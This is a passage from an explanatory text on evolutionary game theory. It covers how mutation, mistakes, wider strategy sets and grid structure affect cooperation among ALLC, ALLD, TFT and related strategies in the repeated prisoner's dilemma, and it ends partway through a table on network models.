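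Under weak selection the requirement is less strict. *Mutation-Selection Equilibrium in Games with Multiple Strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2009) derives each strategy's average share for any mutation rate, provided that N is large and N times the selection strength is small. The result depends on the product Nu, and the rare-mutation results apply when Nu is much less than 1. With the running example's payoffs, TFT is the most common strategy if Nu is below about 0.24, and ALLD is the most common if Nu is above it. The lead is small in either case, because weak selection keeps all three shares close to one third.

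Whether mutants are rare depends on the product Nu, so at any fixed mutation rate they stop being rare once the population is large enough. With u = 0.001, Nu already exceeds the threshold of 0.24 at 245 players. Letting N grow before u goes to zero gives a different model, in which mutation steadily supplies all three strategies and the population is seldom uniform.

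## What does steady mutation do in a large population?

When mutation steadily introduces all three strategies into a very large population, the replicator equation applies again, with one small extra term that can stop ALLD from taking over.

### Adding mutation to the equation

Suppose players produce offspring in proportion to their payoff, and an offspring takes up each of the two strategies its parent does not use with probability μ. This μ is a third of the mutation rate u, because a mutant that picks a strategy at random picks its parent's own a third of the time. TFT then loses a fraction 2μ of its own offspring and gains a fraction μ of everyone else's, so

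rate of change of t = t × (TFT's payoff − average payoff) + μ × (average payoff − 3t × TFT's payoff)

The equations for a and d have the same form. With μ = 0 the system is the replicator equation, and with μ = 1/3 every offspring's strategy is random, so all three shares settle at one third.

*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) distinguishes this kind of mutation, which happens at reproduction, from a simpler kind in which players switch strategy at a constant rate, whatever they earn. Without mutation, adding k to everyone's payoff has no effect. With mutation at reproduction, it adds kμ(1 − 3t) to TFT's rate of change, the same term that constant-rate switching would add. A given μ therefore has more effect when everyone's basic payoff is higher.

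### Two critical mutation rates

Bladon and colleagues solved this model for the payoffs of the running example, with w = 1 and a complexity cost of c = 0.8 per match. With these values and no mutation, all three strategies earn the same payoff in an unstable mixture of about 10% ALLD, 53% TFT and 38% ALLC.

Mutation changes this at two critical rates:

| Mutation rate μ | Mixed state | State near all ALLD |
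|---|---|---|
| below about 0.0016 | unstable | stable |
| 0.0016 to about 0.005 | stable | stable |
| above about 0.005 | stable | does not exist |

In the middle range, the starting mix determines which state the population reaches. Above 0.005, every population that starts with a mixture ends in the mixed state, however many defectors it has at first.

The collapse of defection at the upper rate follows from the payoffs. In a population of defectors, TFT earns 8.3 per match after its cost, and ALLD earns 10. This gap of 1.7 shrinks as TFT spreads and closes when TFT reaches 10.1%. Selection therefore removes the most TFT players when their share is about 5%, because there are few to remove when TFT is rare and the gap is small when TFT is close to 10%. If mutation supplies TFT players faster than selection removes them even at that peak, their share climbs past 10%, and they then take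 over because they earn more than defectors. Just below μ = 0.005, the defecting state consists of about 94% ALLD, 5.5% TFT and less than 1% ALLC.

More mutation is not always better, because it also adds defectors to the mixed state. The next table shows the composition of that state at c = 0.8. These figures come from solving the equation and do not appear in the paper.

| μ | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Cooperative moves |
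|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 36% | 10% | 53% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 32% | 14% | 54% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 52% |
| 1/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% |

Cooperation does best just above the upper critical rate, where the defecting state has gone and mutation does not yet add many defectors.

Bladon and colleagues compared four update rules, all of which pick two players at random and let one replace the other:

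- **Moran:** the chance of replacement depends on the reproducing player's fitness as a multiple of the average.
- **Linear Moran:** it depends on how far that player's fitness lies above or below the average.
- **Local:** it depends on the difference in fitness between the two players.
- **Fermi:** it depends on the same difference, through an S-shaped curve that levels off when the difference is large.

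All four update rules give the same sequence of states, but the critical mutation rates differ. The lower critical rate is highest under the Fermi rule, followed by the local, linear Moran and Moran rules. A mutation rate just high enough to hold the mixture steady under the Moran rule is therefore too low under the other three.

### How mutation makes a repeating cycle possible

Just below the lower critical rate, the population can circle the unstable mixture forever on a limit cycle, an isolated closed orbit. Without mutation, the replicator equation has no limit cycles for three strategies. They require at least four, according to Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026) in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*.

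With mutation, three strategies are enough. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (2024) cites a rigorous proof of this for circulant payoff tables, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, as in rock-paper-scissors. The table for ALLC, ALLD and TFT is not circulant, so the evidence for these strategies comes from numerical work by Bladon and colleagues and, in more detail, by Toupo and colleagues.

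Toupo and colleagues used their model of endless matches, in which TFT pays a cost c in every round, and allowed mutation in only one direction at a time, such as from TFT to ALLC. Each of the six possible directions produced stable limit cycles for some combinations of μ and c, and the population always moved through the strategies in the same order as under rare mutation. The cycles do not require mutation from ALLD to TFT, which would seem the most obvious help for cooperation. Even mutation from TFT to ALLC can produce them, though it turns the strategy that restrains defectors into the one they exploit.

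Without mutation, the cycles probably widen because each strategy becomes rarer every time round, which makes the next outbreak of defection larger. Mutation into a strategy has the most effect when that strategy is rare. Mutation in any one of the six possible directions, from one strategy to another, would therefore keep one strategy's share from falling too low and limit how wide the cycle can get.

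If TFT mutates to ALLC and the cost is c = 0.1 per round, the equations of Toupo and colleagues give a stable mixture of all three strategies when the mutation rate μ is between about 6.4% and 11%. As μ falls below 6.4%, the mixture becomes unstable and a cycle appears around it, growing gradually from zero size as μ falls further. Mathematicians call this a supercritical Hopf bifurcation.

The other event, a homoclinic bifurcation, destroys the cycle. As the cycle widens, it approaches a saddle, a resting point that attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. The population slows down near the saddle, so each round takes longer, and a round would take infinitely long once the cycle touches the saddle. With slightly less mutation, the path no longer closes and the population moves to ALLD. ALLD also wins when mutation is above 11%, because mutation then removes TFT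 so fast that the mixture disappears.

Even when the cycle exists, an all-ALLD population in this example stays that way because defectors never mutate. Whether a population cycles or ends up defecting therefore depends on its starting mix. The same holds when ALLD mutates into ALLC, except that the defecting state then contains some ALLC. Cooperation does better when every strategy mutates into every other. In this case, Toupo and colleagues found a range of μ and c in which the defecting state disappears and the population reaches the cycle from practically every starting mix.

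The amount of cooperation in a cycle depends on how long each phase lasts. In one run, where defectors mutated to ALLC with probability 0.08 and TFT's cost was 0.04 per round, ALLC and TFT made up nearly the whole population for most of the cycle, and ALLD appeared in significant numbers only in short spikes.

In each case, cycles occur at arbitrarily small mutation rates μ, provided the cost c is suitably small too. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that this holds for any pattern of mutation, but they checked only a handful of patterns, informally. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that cycles at very low mutation rates also depend on which strategies are available. They used constant-rate mutation and matches of a known length. When all strategies cooperated conditionally up to some round and then defected, the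 population always settled at defection if mutation was rare enough. After they added strategies that try to start cooperation or respond to such attempts, cycles persisted however rare mutation became.

### Cycles that chance keeps going

Simulated populations also cycle at mutation rates where the equations settle to a steady mix. At c = 0.8 and μ = 0.05, the equations have no limit cycle under any of the four rules, but in Bladon and colleagues' simulations of 10,000 players, the share of ALLC kept rising and falling under all four.

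After a disturbance, the population spirals back toward its steady mix of strategies. An infinite population would settle there, but in a finite one, random births and deaths disturb it again before it arrives. These random disturbances contain variation at every frequency, and the population responds most strongly to variation near the frequency at which it circles the mix, so the disturbances produce fairly regular cycles.

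To calculate their size, Bladon and colleagues write each share as the value the equations predict plus a random deviation divided by √N. This gives a formula for the power spectrum, which is how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. The formula agreed almost perfectly, for all three strategies, with about 10,000 simulated runs of a population of 12,000 under the Moran rule, with c = 0.8 and μ = 0.01. The spectrum peaked at a frequency of about 0.05, so one cycle takes 2π/0.05, or about 126 units of time. In one unit the rule draws as many pairs as there are players, and about half the draws lead to a replacement, so a cycle lasts roughly 63 generations.

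Because of the division by √N, a population 100 times larger has cycles a tenth of the size. Bladon and colleagues estimate that the cycles can remain about as large as the shares themselves in populations of up to about 10,000. Whether they do depends on how close the mutation rate is to the lower critical value. There the pull towards the steady mix becomes very weak, and the predicted size of the cycles grows without limit. Their formula, applied to the Moran rule at c = 0.8, gives the typical distance of ALLD's share from its average:

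| Players (N) | μ = 0.003 (average 10.8%) | μ = 0.01 (average 14.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 100,000 | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

At μ = 0.003 and 10,000 players, the share of defectors often falls to half its average or rises to one and a half times that. At μ = 0.01 the swings are only about a fifth of the average. The method used to estimate these swings breaks down in small populations. With 1,000 players and μ = 0.003, it gives a typical deviation of 20 percentage points around an average ALLD share of only 10.8%. It also does not describe jumps to another state. At μ = 0.003 the defecting state is still stable, and a large enough swing can carry the population there.

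A limit cycle and a cycle sustained by chance can look alike in a short record, so a single run is a poor guide to what the equations do. As N increases, the limit cycle keeps its size while the cycle sustained by chance shrinks. Anyone who watches a population for much less than 63 generations may see no cycle at all and conclude that cooperation, or defection, has won.

### Chaos with a fourth strategy

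With three strategies, the state of the population is a point in a triangle, and the equations allow only one path through each point. Paths therefore cannot cross, so the population must settle into a steady state or approach a loop. With a fourth strategy, the paths have a third dimension in which to pass around each other, so they can stay irregular forever.

In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied populations of simple strategies whose next move depends only on the previous round. They found that the level of cooperation could oscillate regularly or jump up and down with no apparent pattern. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) reports chaos in a population close to the one considered here, with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift. Matches are endless, players occasionally make mistakes,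 and each strategy can mutate into the others. Chaos appears as the cost of cooperating changes relative to its benefit. Tiny differences in the strategies' starting shares then grow over time, so nobody could predict the mix far ahead, even though the equations contain no randomness.

### Does mutation raise cooperation?

In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023), players choose from a continuous range of strategies. Each strategy consists of two numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. TFT is (1, 0), ALLC is (1, 1) and ALLD is (0, 0). Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Matches are endless. A player who cooperates loses c (here the cost of cooperating, not TFT's complexity cost) and gives the other player a larger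 benefit b.

In each step of the simulations, every player either adopts a random strategy, with probability u, or compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player and is more likely to copy that player if that player earns more. Most populations had 100 or 200 players, and each simulation ran for at least a billion updates. When mutants were extremely rare, cooperation was low if the cost of cooperating exceeded half the benefit. With u = 0.01, cooperation was high even when the cost was well above half the benefit. The best mutation rates for 100 players were between 0.01 and 0.03.

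As the mutation rate u fell from 1, where all strategies are random and half of all moves are cooperative, the cooperation rate first dropped almost to zero. It jumped to nearly one at around u = 0.1 and was close to zero again at around u = 0.0001. The same pattern appeared with strategies that also take the player's own last move into account, though slightly higher mutation rates worked best for cooperation.

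To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues limited the strategies to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten. With 100 players and a cost of cooperating equal to 70% of the benefit, about 90% of moves were cooperative when the mutation rate u was between roughly 0.025 and 0.06, and practically everyone defected when u was below 0.004. Mutation helps cooperation by supplying GTFT players to a defecting population until there are enough of them to prosper, which is also why the defecting state disappears in the model of Bladon and colleagues. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperating population, which slows the drift to ALLC, as frequent invasions did in Brandt and Sigmund's model.

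When a second copy of ALLD replaced ALLC, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, so here too the collapse of cooperation depends on drift to ALLC.

A large population favours ALLD when mutation is very rare, but it can favour cooperation when mutation is frequent. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations of up to 100,000 players with strategies that remember one or two rounds. In games where a cooperator gives up nearly as much as the other player gains, populations of 100 mostly failed to sustain cooperation. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating when the mutation rate was between 0.005 and 0.05. More mutation shortened spells of cooperation among 100 players, but among 500 or 1,000 it had no effect or lengthened them, until mutation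 was frequent enough to overwhelm selection. Nowak attributes this to the varied community of reciprocating strategies that a large population can hold, which slows the drift to ALLC.

These results depend on which mutants arrive. Nowak's mutants are often close to the extremes of always or never cooperating in a given situation, whereas Tkadlec and colleagues draw theirs evenly from the whole range. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) re-examined reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, assuming that some strategies are harder to reach by mutation than others. Reasonable alternatives to equal mutation led to less cooperation. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* adds that mutation usually gives the largest immediate benefit to ALLD, because random newcomers include many players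 whom a defector can exploit. Cooperation gains only under special conditions, such as intermediate mutation rates, and it gains less directly, because the descendants of mutants change the mix of opponents that everyone else meets.

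## Do the results survive mistakes and a wider choice of strategies?

Most of the results so far assume that players never make a wrong move and can choose only from ALLC, ALLD and TFT. Both assumptions help cooperation. Mistakes do little harm in short matches but a lot in long ones, where TFT had looked strongest. Allowing more strategies reduces cooperation somewhat, but it also lets in strategies that cope with mistakes better than TFT.

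### One wrong move between two TFT players

Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and player A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects (mistake) | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | defects |
| 4 | defects | cooperates |
| 5 | cooperates | defects |

When two tit-for-tat players meet, each copies the other's last move, so a single mistaken defection passes back and forth between them. In the running example, each then averages (5 + 0.1)/2 = 2.55 a round instead of 3. They keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. If that player cooperates by accident, both cooperate again. If that player defects by accident, both defect until another mistake restarts the alternation.

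The long-run average follows from how often these changes happen. Let e be the small chance that a player makes the wrong move.

- Mutual cooperation turns into a feud with chance 2e per round, because either player can slip.
- A feud turns into mutual cooperation with chance e and into mutual defection with chance e.
- Mutual defection turns into a feud with chance 2e.

In a long match, the changes from cooperation to feud must balance the changes back, so the players spend half as much time cooperating as feuding. The same holds for mutual defection. They therefore feud half the time, cooperate a quarter of the time and defect a quarter of the time. A feud pays (T + S)/2 per round, so the average is

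(T + R + P + S)/4

which is 2.275 in the running example. The chance e has cancelled out, so rarer mistakes only mean that the match must be longer before the average applies.

An ALLC player never retaliates, so a mistake in a match between ALLC and TFT disrupts cooperation for only a round or two. In an endless match with rare mistakes, an ALLC player in a TFT population earns almost 3 a round, the TFT players earn 2.275 and an ALLD player earns about 1. Defectors still can't invade a TFT population directly. But ALLC, which without mistakes could spread among TFT players only by luck, now has a payoff advantage, and once it has spread, defectors can invade.

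### Long matches stop helping TFT

In a ten-round match of the running example, with a 1% chance of error on every move, two TFT players earn 29.50 each, while an ALLC player earns 29.65 from a TFT partner. The gap of 0.16 hurts TFT about as much as a small complexity cost. In a 100-round match, a feud can last much longer, and the payoffs are 263 and 296 respectively.

The next table shows how much time a population spends at TFT if mutations are very rare. The figures come from the takeover formulas in the earlier sections, using payoffs with and without mistakes, w = 1 and no complexity cost.

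| Players | Rounds | No mistakes | 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 81% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 57% | 28% |
| 100 | 100 | 88% | 40% |

Without mistakes, longer matches always favored TFT, and in the 2005 model of cycles the population, averaged over time, could consist entirely of TFT players. With mistakes, longer matches don't always favor TFT, because the outcome depends on the number of mistakes per match. If each player errs in 1% of moves, a match between two players has an average of 0.2 mistakes in ten rounds and 2 in a hundred.

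TFT has an advantage when it is rare among ALLC players. If an ALLC player defects by accident, a TFT partner defects once in return, earns 5 and suffers no retaliation. The proportions of ALLC and TFT therefore settle into a stable mixture instead of drifting. In the ten-round example, this mixture is 47% ALLC, which is enough for defectors to invade.

### Mistakes in a very large population

Brandt and Sigmund also apply the replicator equation to their cost-and-benefit version of the game when players make mistakes. After each round, there is a fixed chance that another round follows.

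If TFT starts below a threshold, ALLD takes over. Above the threshold, the population circles forever around a mixture of all three strategies. With ten rounds on average, a benefit three times the cost and mistakes on 1% of moves, the formulas give a threshold of 6.7% TFT and a center of 57% ALLC, 5% ALLD and 38% TFT. Defectors never quite disappear, as they did after a failed invasion without mistakes, but their average share falls to 0.6% if only 0.1% of moves are mistakes.

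The result is different in endless matches, because even the rarest mistake eventually happens. TFT's average share then stays near the ratio of cost to benefit, as described earlier. If players cooperate by accident k times as often as they defect by accident, ALLC and ALLD split the rest in the ratio k to 1. The equal shares that Baek and colleagues found are the case k = 1. With k = 1/4 and a cost of half the benefit, the averages are 10% ALLC, 40% ALLD and 50% TFT.

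If players never cooperate by accident (k = 0), no mistake can end mutual defection. Two TFT players in an endless match then end up defecting forever and earn no more than two ALLD players. The formula (T + R + P + S)/4 holds only when both kinds of mistake are equally likely.

Baek and colleagues also added mutation at a rate far below the mistake rate. The population then spirals into the central mixture instead of circling it. Mutation raises ALLC's share there above ALLD's if the cost of cooperating is less than about a third of the benefit. But with mistakes on 1% of moves, a mutation rate of 0.0001 and a cost of one fifth of the benefit, their formula moves each share by only about 0.025 percentage points.

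### Forgiving some defections

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) ends the feud by forgiving some defections. If it forgives each defection with probability q, a feud between two GTFT players lasts for (1 − q)/q further defections on average. That is nine if they forgive one defection in ten and four if they forgive one in five.

Too much generosity invites exploitation. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R at first. In the next round the GTFT partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the defector R − S. Defecting doesn't pay if

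q < 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

In the running example, the limit on forgiveness is 1 − 2/2.9, or 31%. When a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, the limit is 1 − c/b, so a smaller c relative to b allows more forgiveness.

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* tested how generosity fares when players can have any probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and any probability after the other player defects. Populations of 100 spent long periods near generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) when cooperating cost a fifth of the benefit, and mostly defected when it cost three fifths. The study also found that, under weak selection, a generous strategy does best only if the cost is below a quarter of the benefit.

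GTFT solves the problem of feuds, but like TFT, it still allows ALLC to spread by drift, because GTFT and ALLC players behave almost identically toward each other. The cycle from cooperation to defection therefore continues.

### Two cooperators and one defector

The three-strategy model may also favor cooperation because two of its three strategies cooperate. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen argue that a model should include every strategy that uses the same information. A strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, as TFT does, needs an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. The five strategies missing from the model include suspicious TFT, which defects first and then copies the opponent's last move, and a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects.

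They simulated a population of 20 with a mutation rate of 0.001 and payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They first varied the chance of another round, then fixed it at 0.9 and varied the population size. The three-strategy model overestimated cooperation, and including the other strategies had what they call a "modest but noticeable" effect.

The rare-mutation method gives the size of the effect for these payoffs, assuming the odds of copying a strategy grow exponentially with its payoff advantage per round. The figures below are for 20 players and an average of ten rounds, and do not come from the article.

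| Strategies available | Cooperative moves if payoffs have no effect | Cooperative moves with selection |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT | 67% | 76% |
| all eight | 50% | 71% |

The first column shows the built-in bias. A population that picks strategies at random cooperates two thirds of the time in one model and half the time in the other. Selection offsets most of this difference. With all eight strategies, TFT still holds the population 67% of the time, compared with 72% in the smaller set. ALLD holds it 19% of the time, and the strategy that cooperates once and then defects holds it 10% of the time.

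The wider set of strategies also gives ALLD a weakness like TFT's. Suspicious TFT and ALLD always defect against each other, so suspicious TFT can spread through a population of defectors by random drift. Once it has taken over, TFT and several other strategies can invade easily. In the calculation, suspicious TFT accounts for about a quarter of all takeovers of ALLD populations.

With only the three strategies, the same calculation gives 4% cooperation when games average two rounds, 59% at four, 76% at ten and 80% at twenty. At ten rounds, cooperation rises from 72% with 10 players to 83% with 100, then falls to 50% with 1,000 if mutations are rare enough. So the earlier pattern, in which TFT does best in populations of moderate size, also appears with these payoffs and this copying rule.

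García and Traulsen cite the 2005 model of cycles as a good illustration but say it would be a poor explanation of why cooperation evolves, because cooperative strategies outnumber defection even when selection is weak. They don't reject the three-strategy model, but they ask modelers to check its results against an unbiased set of strategies. In their own example, the main conclusion still holds after this check.

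### The same check with mistakes

The result is very different when players make mistakes and matches never end. The opening move then no longer matters, so the eight strategies reduce to four: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-TFT, which does the opposite of the opponent's last move. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* models these four in a population of 100, with mistakes on 1% of moves, a selection strength of 0.1 and very rare mutations. The whole population plays ALLD 61.9% of the time.

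ALLD lasts longest because it takes more mutants to replace. A single ALLC player has an advantage in a TFT population, as does a single ALLD player in an ALLC population. But a single TFT player in an ALLD population earns no more than the defectors, and TFT has an advantage only once there is a second TFT player. Anti-TFT is not the cause, since removing it changes the dynamics only slightly.

ALLD was the most common strategy under both weak and strong selection. In the limit of weak selection, ALLD's share is above one quarter by the same amount that ALLC's is below it, while TFT and anti-TFT stay at exactly one quarter. TFT's earlier lead under weak selection and rare mutations required matches without mistakes. The population still cycles through the strategies in the same order, but the share of time it spends at each stage changes.

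### Win-stay, lose-shift

Moves in TFT and its relatives depend only on the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) also uses the player's own last move, repeating it unless it earned P or S. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund called this strategy Pavlov and reported that it was unexpectedly successful in simulations of mixed populations with mutation.

Suppose two WSLS players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident. A earns T and defects again, while B earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, so both switch back to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

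WSLS also keeps ALLC from drifting into the population. A WSLS player who defects by mistake against an ALLC player earns T and keeps defecting until the next mistake, so ALLC earns less than WSLS.

The weak point of WSLS is ALLD. Against a defector, WSLS alternates between cooperating, which earns S, and defecting, which earns P, so the defector exploits it every second round. ALLD averages (T + P)/2 against WSLS, while WSLS earns about R against itself. WSLS therefore resists ALLD only if 2R is greater than T + P. If a cooperator gives up c to give the partner b, this means b > 2c.

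In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof and colleagues added WSLS to their endless matches with mistakes. When only ALLD and WSLS compete, WSLS wins under weak selection if b is more than three times c, and under strong selection if b is more than about 3.6 times c. Adding ALLC does not change the threshold of three. Adding TFT lowers it to two at any selection strength, because TFT can break up a population of defectors and WSLS then only has to resist ALLD. The population spends a negligible share of its time playing TFT.

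They also calculated time shares for 10,000 players with c = 1, and then added a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten:

| Benefit b | ALLD | WSLS | ALLD, with GTFT added | WSLS, with GTFT added | GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 1% | 36% | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 6% | 30% | 2% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 97% | 3% | 94% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GTFT helps most where WSLS fails. At a benefit of 1.5, the limit on forgiveness derived above is one third, and a GTFT that forgives at that rate accounts for only 4% of the time. TFT accounts for at most 2% in each of these cases.

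If WSLS is available and 2R is large enough compared with T + P, drift to ALLC does not eventually ruin every cooperating population, contrary to the earlier conclusion. TFT matters less than it did in the three-strategy model, because other strategies replace it after it helps a population leave defection. The running example, where 2R equals T + P, is exactly at the limit of this payoff condition.

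### Sixteen strategies, and then infinitely many

A strategy that responds to both players' last moves needs a reply to each of four outcomes, which makes 16 strategies without randomness. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* compares all 16 in a population of 100 players who sometimes make mistakes. When the cost of cooperation was low, the population spent 26.0% of the time playing win-stay, lose-shift and 10.9% playing always defect. When the cost was high, it spent 26.6% playing always defect and 7.8% playing win-stay, lose-shift. Under weak selection, always defect overtakes win-stay, lose-shift when the cost rises above about 46% of the benefit. Under strong selection with a low cost, the population plays win-stay, lose-shift almost all the time.

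Letting players also use random strategies made cooperation less common when cooperating reduced a player's payoff only slightly. This was partly because populations often settled on imperfect versions of WSLS, which return to cooperation after mutual defection only some of the time and so take longer to recover from a mistake.

When infinitely many strategies are possible, the results depend heavily on which mutants appear. The study first drew each probability of cooperating evenly between 0 and 1, then switched to a U-shaped distribution, which makes probabilities close to 0 or 1 more common. The switch raised cooperation slightly for most costs of cooperation when players made mistakes on 1% of moves. It raised cooperation much more when they made mistakes on 0.01% of moves, especially at moderate costs. Many of the successful strategies almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation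 and hardly ever otherwise.

The study's oddest result depended on which mutants appeared. When cooperating cost an intermediate share of the benefit, weak selection most favored a strategy that cooperates only after it has cooperated and the opponent has defected. ALLD would easily invade a population playing this strategy. The strategy lasts because mutants with randomly drawn probabilities almost never play exactly ALLD, and it behaves like ALLD itself against nearly all the mutants that do appear.

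### No strategy is safe from every sequence of mutants

If players can use any strategy, even one that remembers the whole match, no strategy is evolutionarily stable. García and van Veelen (2016, *In and out of equilibrium I*) also prove that when matches are likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift into the population and give a second mutant an advantage. They call this a stepping-stone path.

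In one such path, found in the three-strategy model, ALLC drifts into a TFT population and lets ALLD invade. In another, suspicious TFT drifts into an ALLD population and lets TFT invade. Because the paths lead out of both cooperation and defection, the theorem does not predict that either one wins. According to García and van Veelen, populations with an unlimited set of strategies move between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. Simulations can therefore measure how long a population stays at each level, but they cannot find a strategy that keeps it there permanently.

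This confirms the three-strategy model's conclusion that TFT cannot last forever, and shows that ALLD cannot either. In that model, without mistakes, ALLD is the only strategy that is a strict best reply to itself. This holds only because the model leaves out suspicious TFT, which does as well as ALLD against a population of defectors.

Mistakes can block some of these paths. Two strategies that play identically in an error-free match usually play differently after a wrong move, so a mutant that was neutral gains or loses. ALLC gains among TFT players and loses among WSLS players. Imhof and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Fudenberg and Maskin that, in repeated games with mistakes, WSLS is evolutionarily stable among strategies of finite complexity and TFT is not. Mistakes therefore weaken TFT but also allow a cooperative strategy to be stable.

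## What changes when players meet only their neighbours?

In a well-mixed population, players who use a rare strategy hardly ever meet each other, which is why a few TFT players among many defectors usually fail. Many models instead place the players on a grid like a chessboard, where each player plays against and copies only its neighbours. A strategy then spreads to adjacent squares, so players who use it end up side by side.

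### A pair of TFT players among defectors

One step of a typical grid simulation goes as follows:

1. Every player plays a match against each of its four neighbours (above, below, left and right) and adds up the payoffs. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so nobody sits on a border.
2. Every player looks at its own total and those of its neighbours, and picks the strategy with the highest total.
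3. All players switch at the same time, the totals go back to zero, and the next step begins.

In some versions, the four diagonal players also count as neighbours, only one random player revises their strategy at a time, or players sometimes copy a lower earner.

Suppose two TFT players sit side by side in a large grid of defectors, with the payoffs of the running example. Each earns 30 from the other and 9.1 from each of its three ALLD neighbours, or 57.3 in all. A defector next to one of them earns 14 + 3 × 10 = 44, and every other defector earns 40. The patch looks like this, with the TFT players in bold:

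| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 44 | **57.3** | **57.3** | 44 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 40 |

All six adjacent defectors have a neighbour that scored 57.3, so they all switch to tit-for-tat. The patch grows from 2 players to 8, then 18, then 32, and covers a grid of 100 by 100 after 99 steps. It grows this way only if matches last at least four rounds.

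In a well-mixed population of 10,000, TFT needs more than 530 players before it earns more than ALLD. On the grid, two adjacent TFT players are enough, because each plays a quarter of its matches against the other, far above the 5.3% threshold. A single TFT player still fails under this rule, since it earns 36.4 and its neighbours each earn 44.

If 100 TFT players are scattered at random over the 10,000 squares, the grid contains two adjacent pairs on average, and the chance of at least one pair is 86%. On a grid of a million squares, about 1,000 TFT players, or 0.1% of the population, give the same odds. The starting share that TFT needs therefore falls as the grid grows, whereas in a well-mixed population it stays at 5.3%.

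Random copying can also turn a single TFT player into two. Suppose one random player at a time adopts a neighbour's strategy, with higher earners more likely to be copied. A lone TFT player then has a 48% chance of gaining a second TFT player before it disappears, about the same as in a large well-mixed population. On the grid, though, TFT has the advantage once there are two TFT players.

### When ALLC players are on the grid too

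A defector with one ALLC neighbour and three ALLD neighbours earns 80, more than either TFT player in the patch above. Defectors can therefore spread wherever they have ALLC players to exploit.

Szabó, Antal and colleagues, in *On the Role of External Constraints*, simulated the three strategies on grids of 200 by 200 up to 1,500 by 1,500 players. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, defecting against a cooperator earned b points (between 1 and 2), and every other outcome earned 0. They ignored tit-for-tat's loss in the first round. A randomly chosen player compared its total score with a random neighbour's and copied the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had scored more.

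Without TFT, ALLD eventually eliminated ALLC. With TFT, ALLD spread at first if ALLC was common and TFT rare, but it ran out of ALLC players to exploit and then died out. The remaining ALLC and TFT players all earned 4, so nobody had a reason to copy anyone and the pattern stopped changing. As under the replicator equation, the final shares depended on the starting mix.

Mutation removes this dependence on the starting conditions, but the outcome still depends on the kind of mutation. When 2% of revising players took up one of the other two strategies at random, TFT dominated the grid. Small islands of ALLC formed among the TFT players, ALLD invaded some of them, and the surrounding TFT players then eliminated the defectors. When the 2% always took up ALLC, the islands grew large, and bands of defectors spread through them, followed by TFT players. Average payoffs were lower than with random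 mutants because defectors exploited the additional ALLC players. TFT disappeared once the rate of mutation to ALLC passed 13.3%, and ALLD disappeared once it passed 36.8%.

*A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* (Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau, 2022) studies how cooperation might have begun among molecules before life existed, using a grid of 128 by 128 players. ALLC, ALLD, TFT and a strategy that moves at random each started on a quarter of the squares. Every player played 2,000 rounds against each of its eight neighbours, then copied the highest scorer among them. When players made no mistakes, ALLD surged briefly before TFT took over most of the grid, and most runs stopped changing within a few tens of steps. The random strategy vanished so quickly that the researchers left it out of later runs.

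### Where one, two or three strategies survive

TFT had no complexity cost in these two models. In a very large well-mixed population without mutation, even a tiny cost eventually lets ALLD take over. In *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) found that TFT can survive a large cost on a grid. They used the same simple payoffs, with b for defecting on a cooperator, and subtracted a cost c from TFT's earnings in each round. Players mostly copied neighbours who earned more, but occasionally one who earned less.

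Researchers have compared the square grid with a random network in which every player also has four neighbours, but those neighbours can be anywhere in the population.

| Network | Temptation b | Cost c of TFT | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | very close to 1 | high | ALLC and ALLD |
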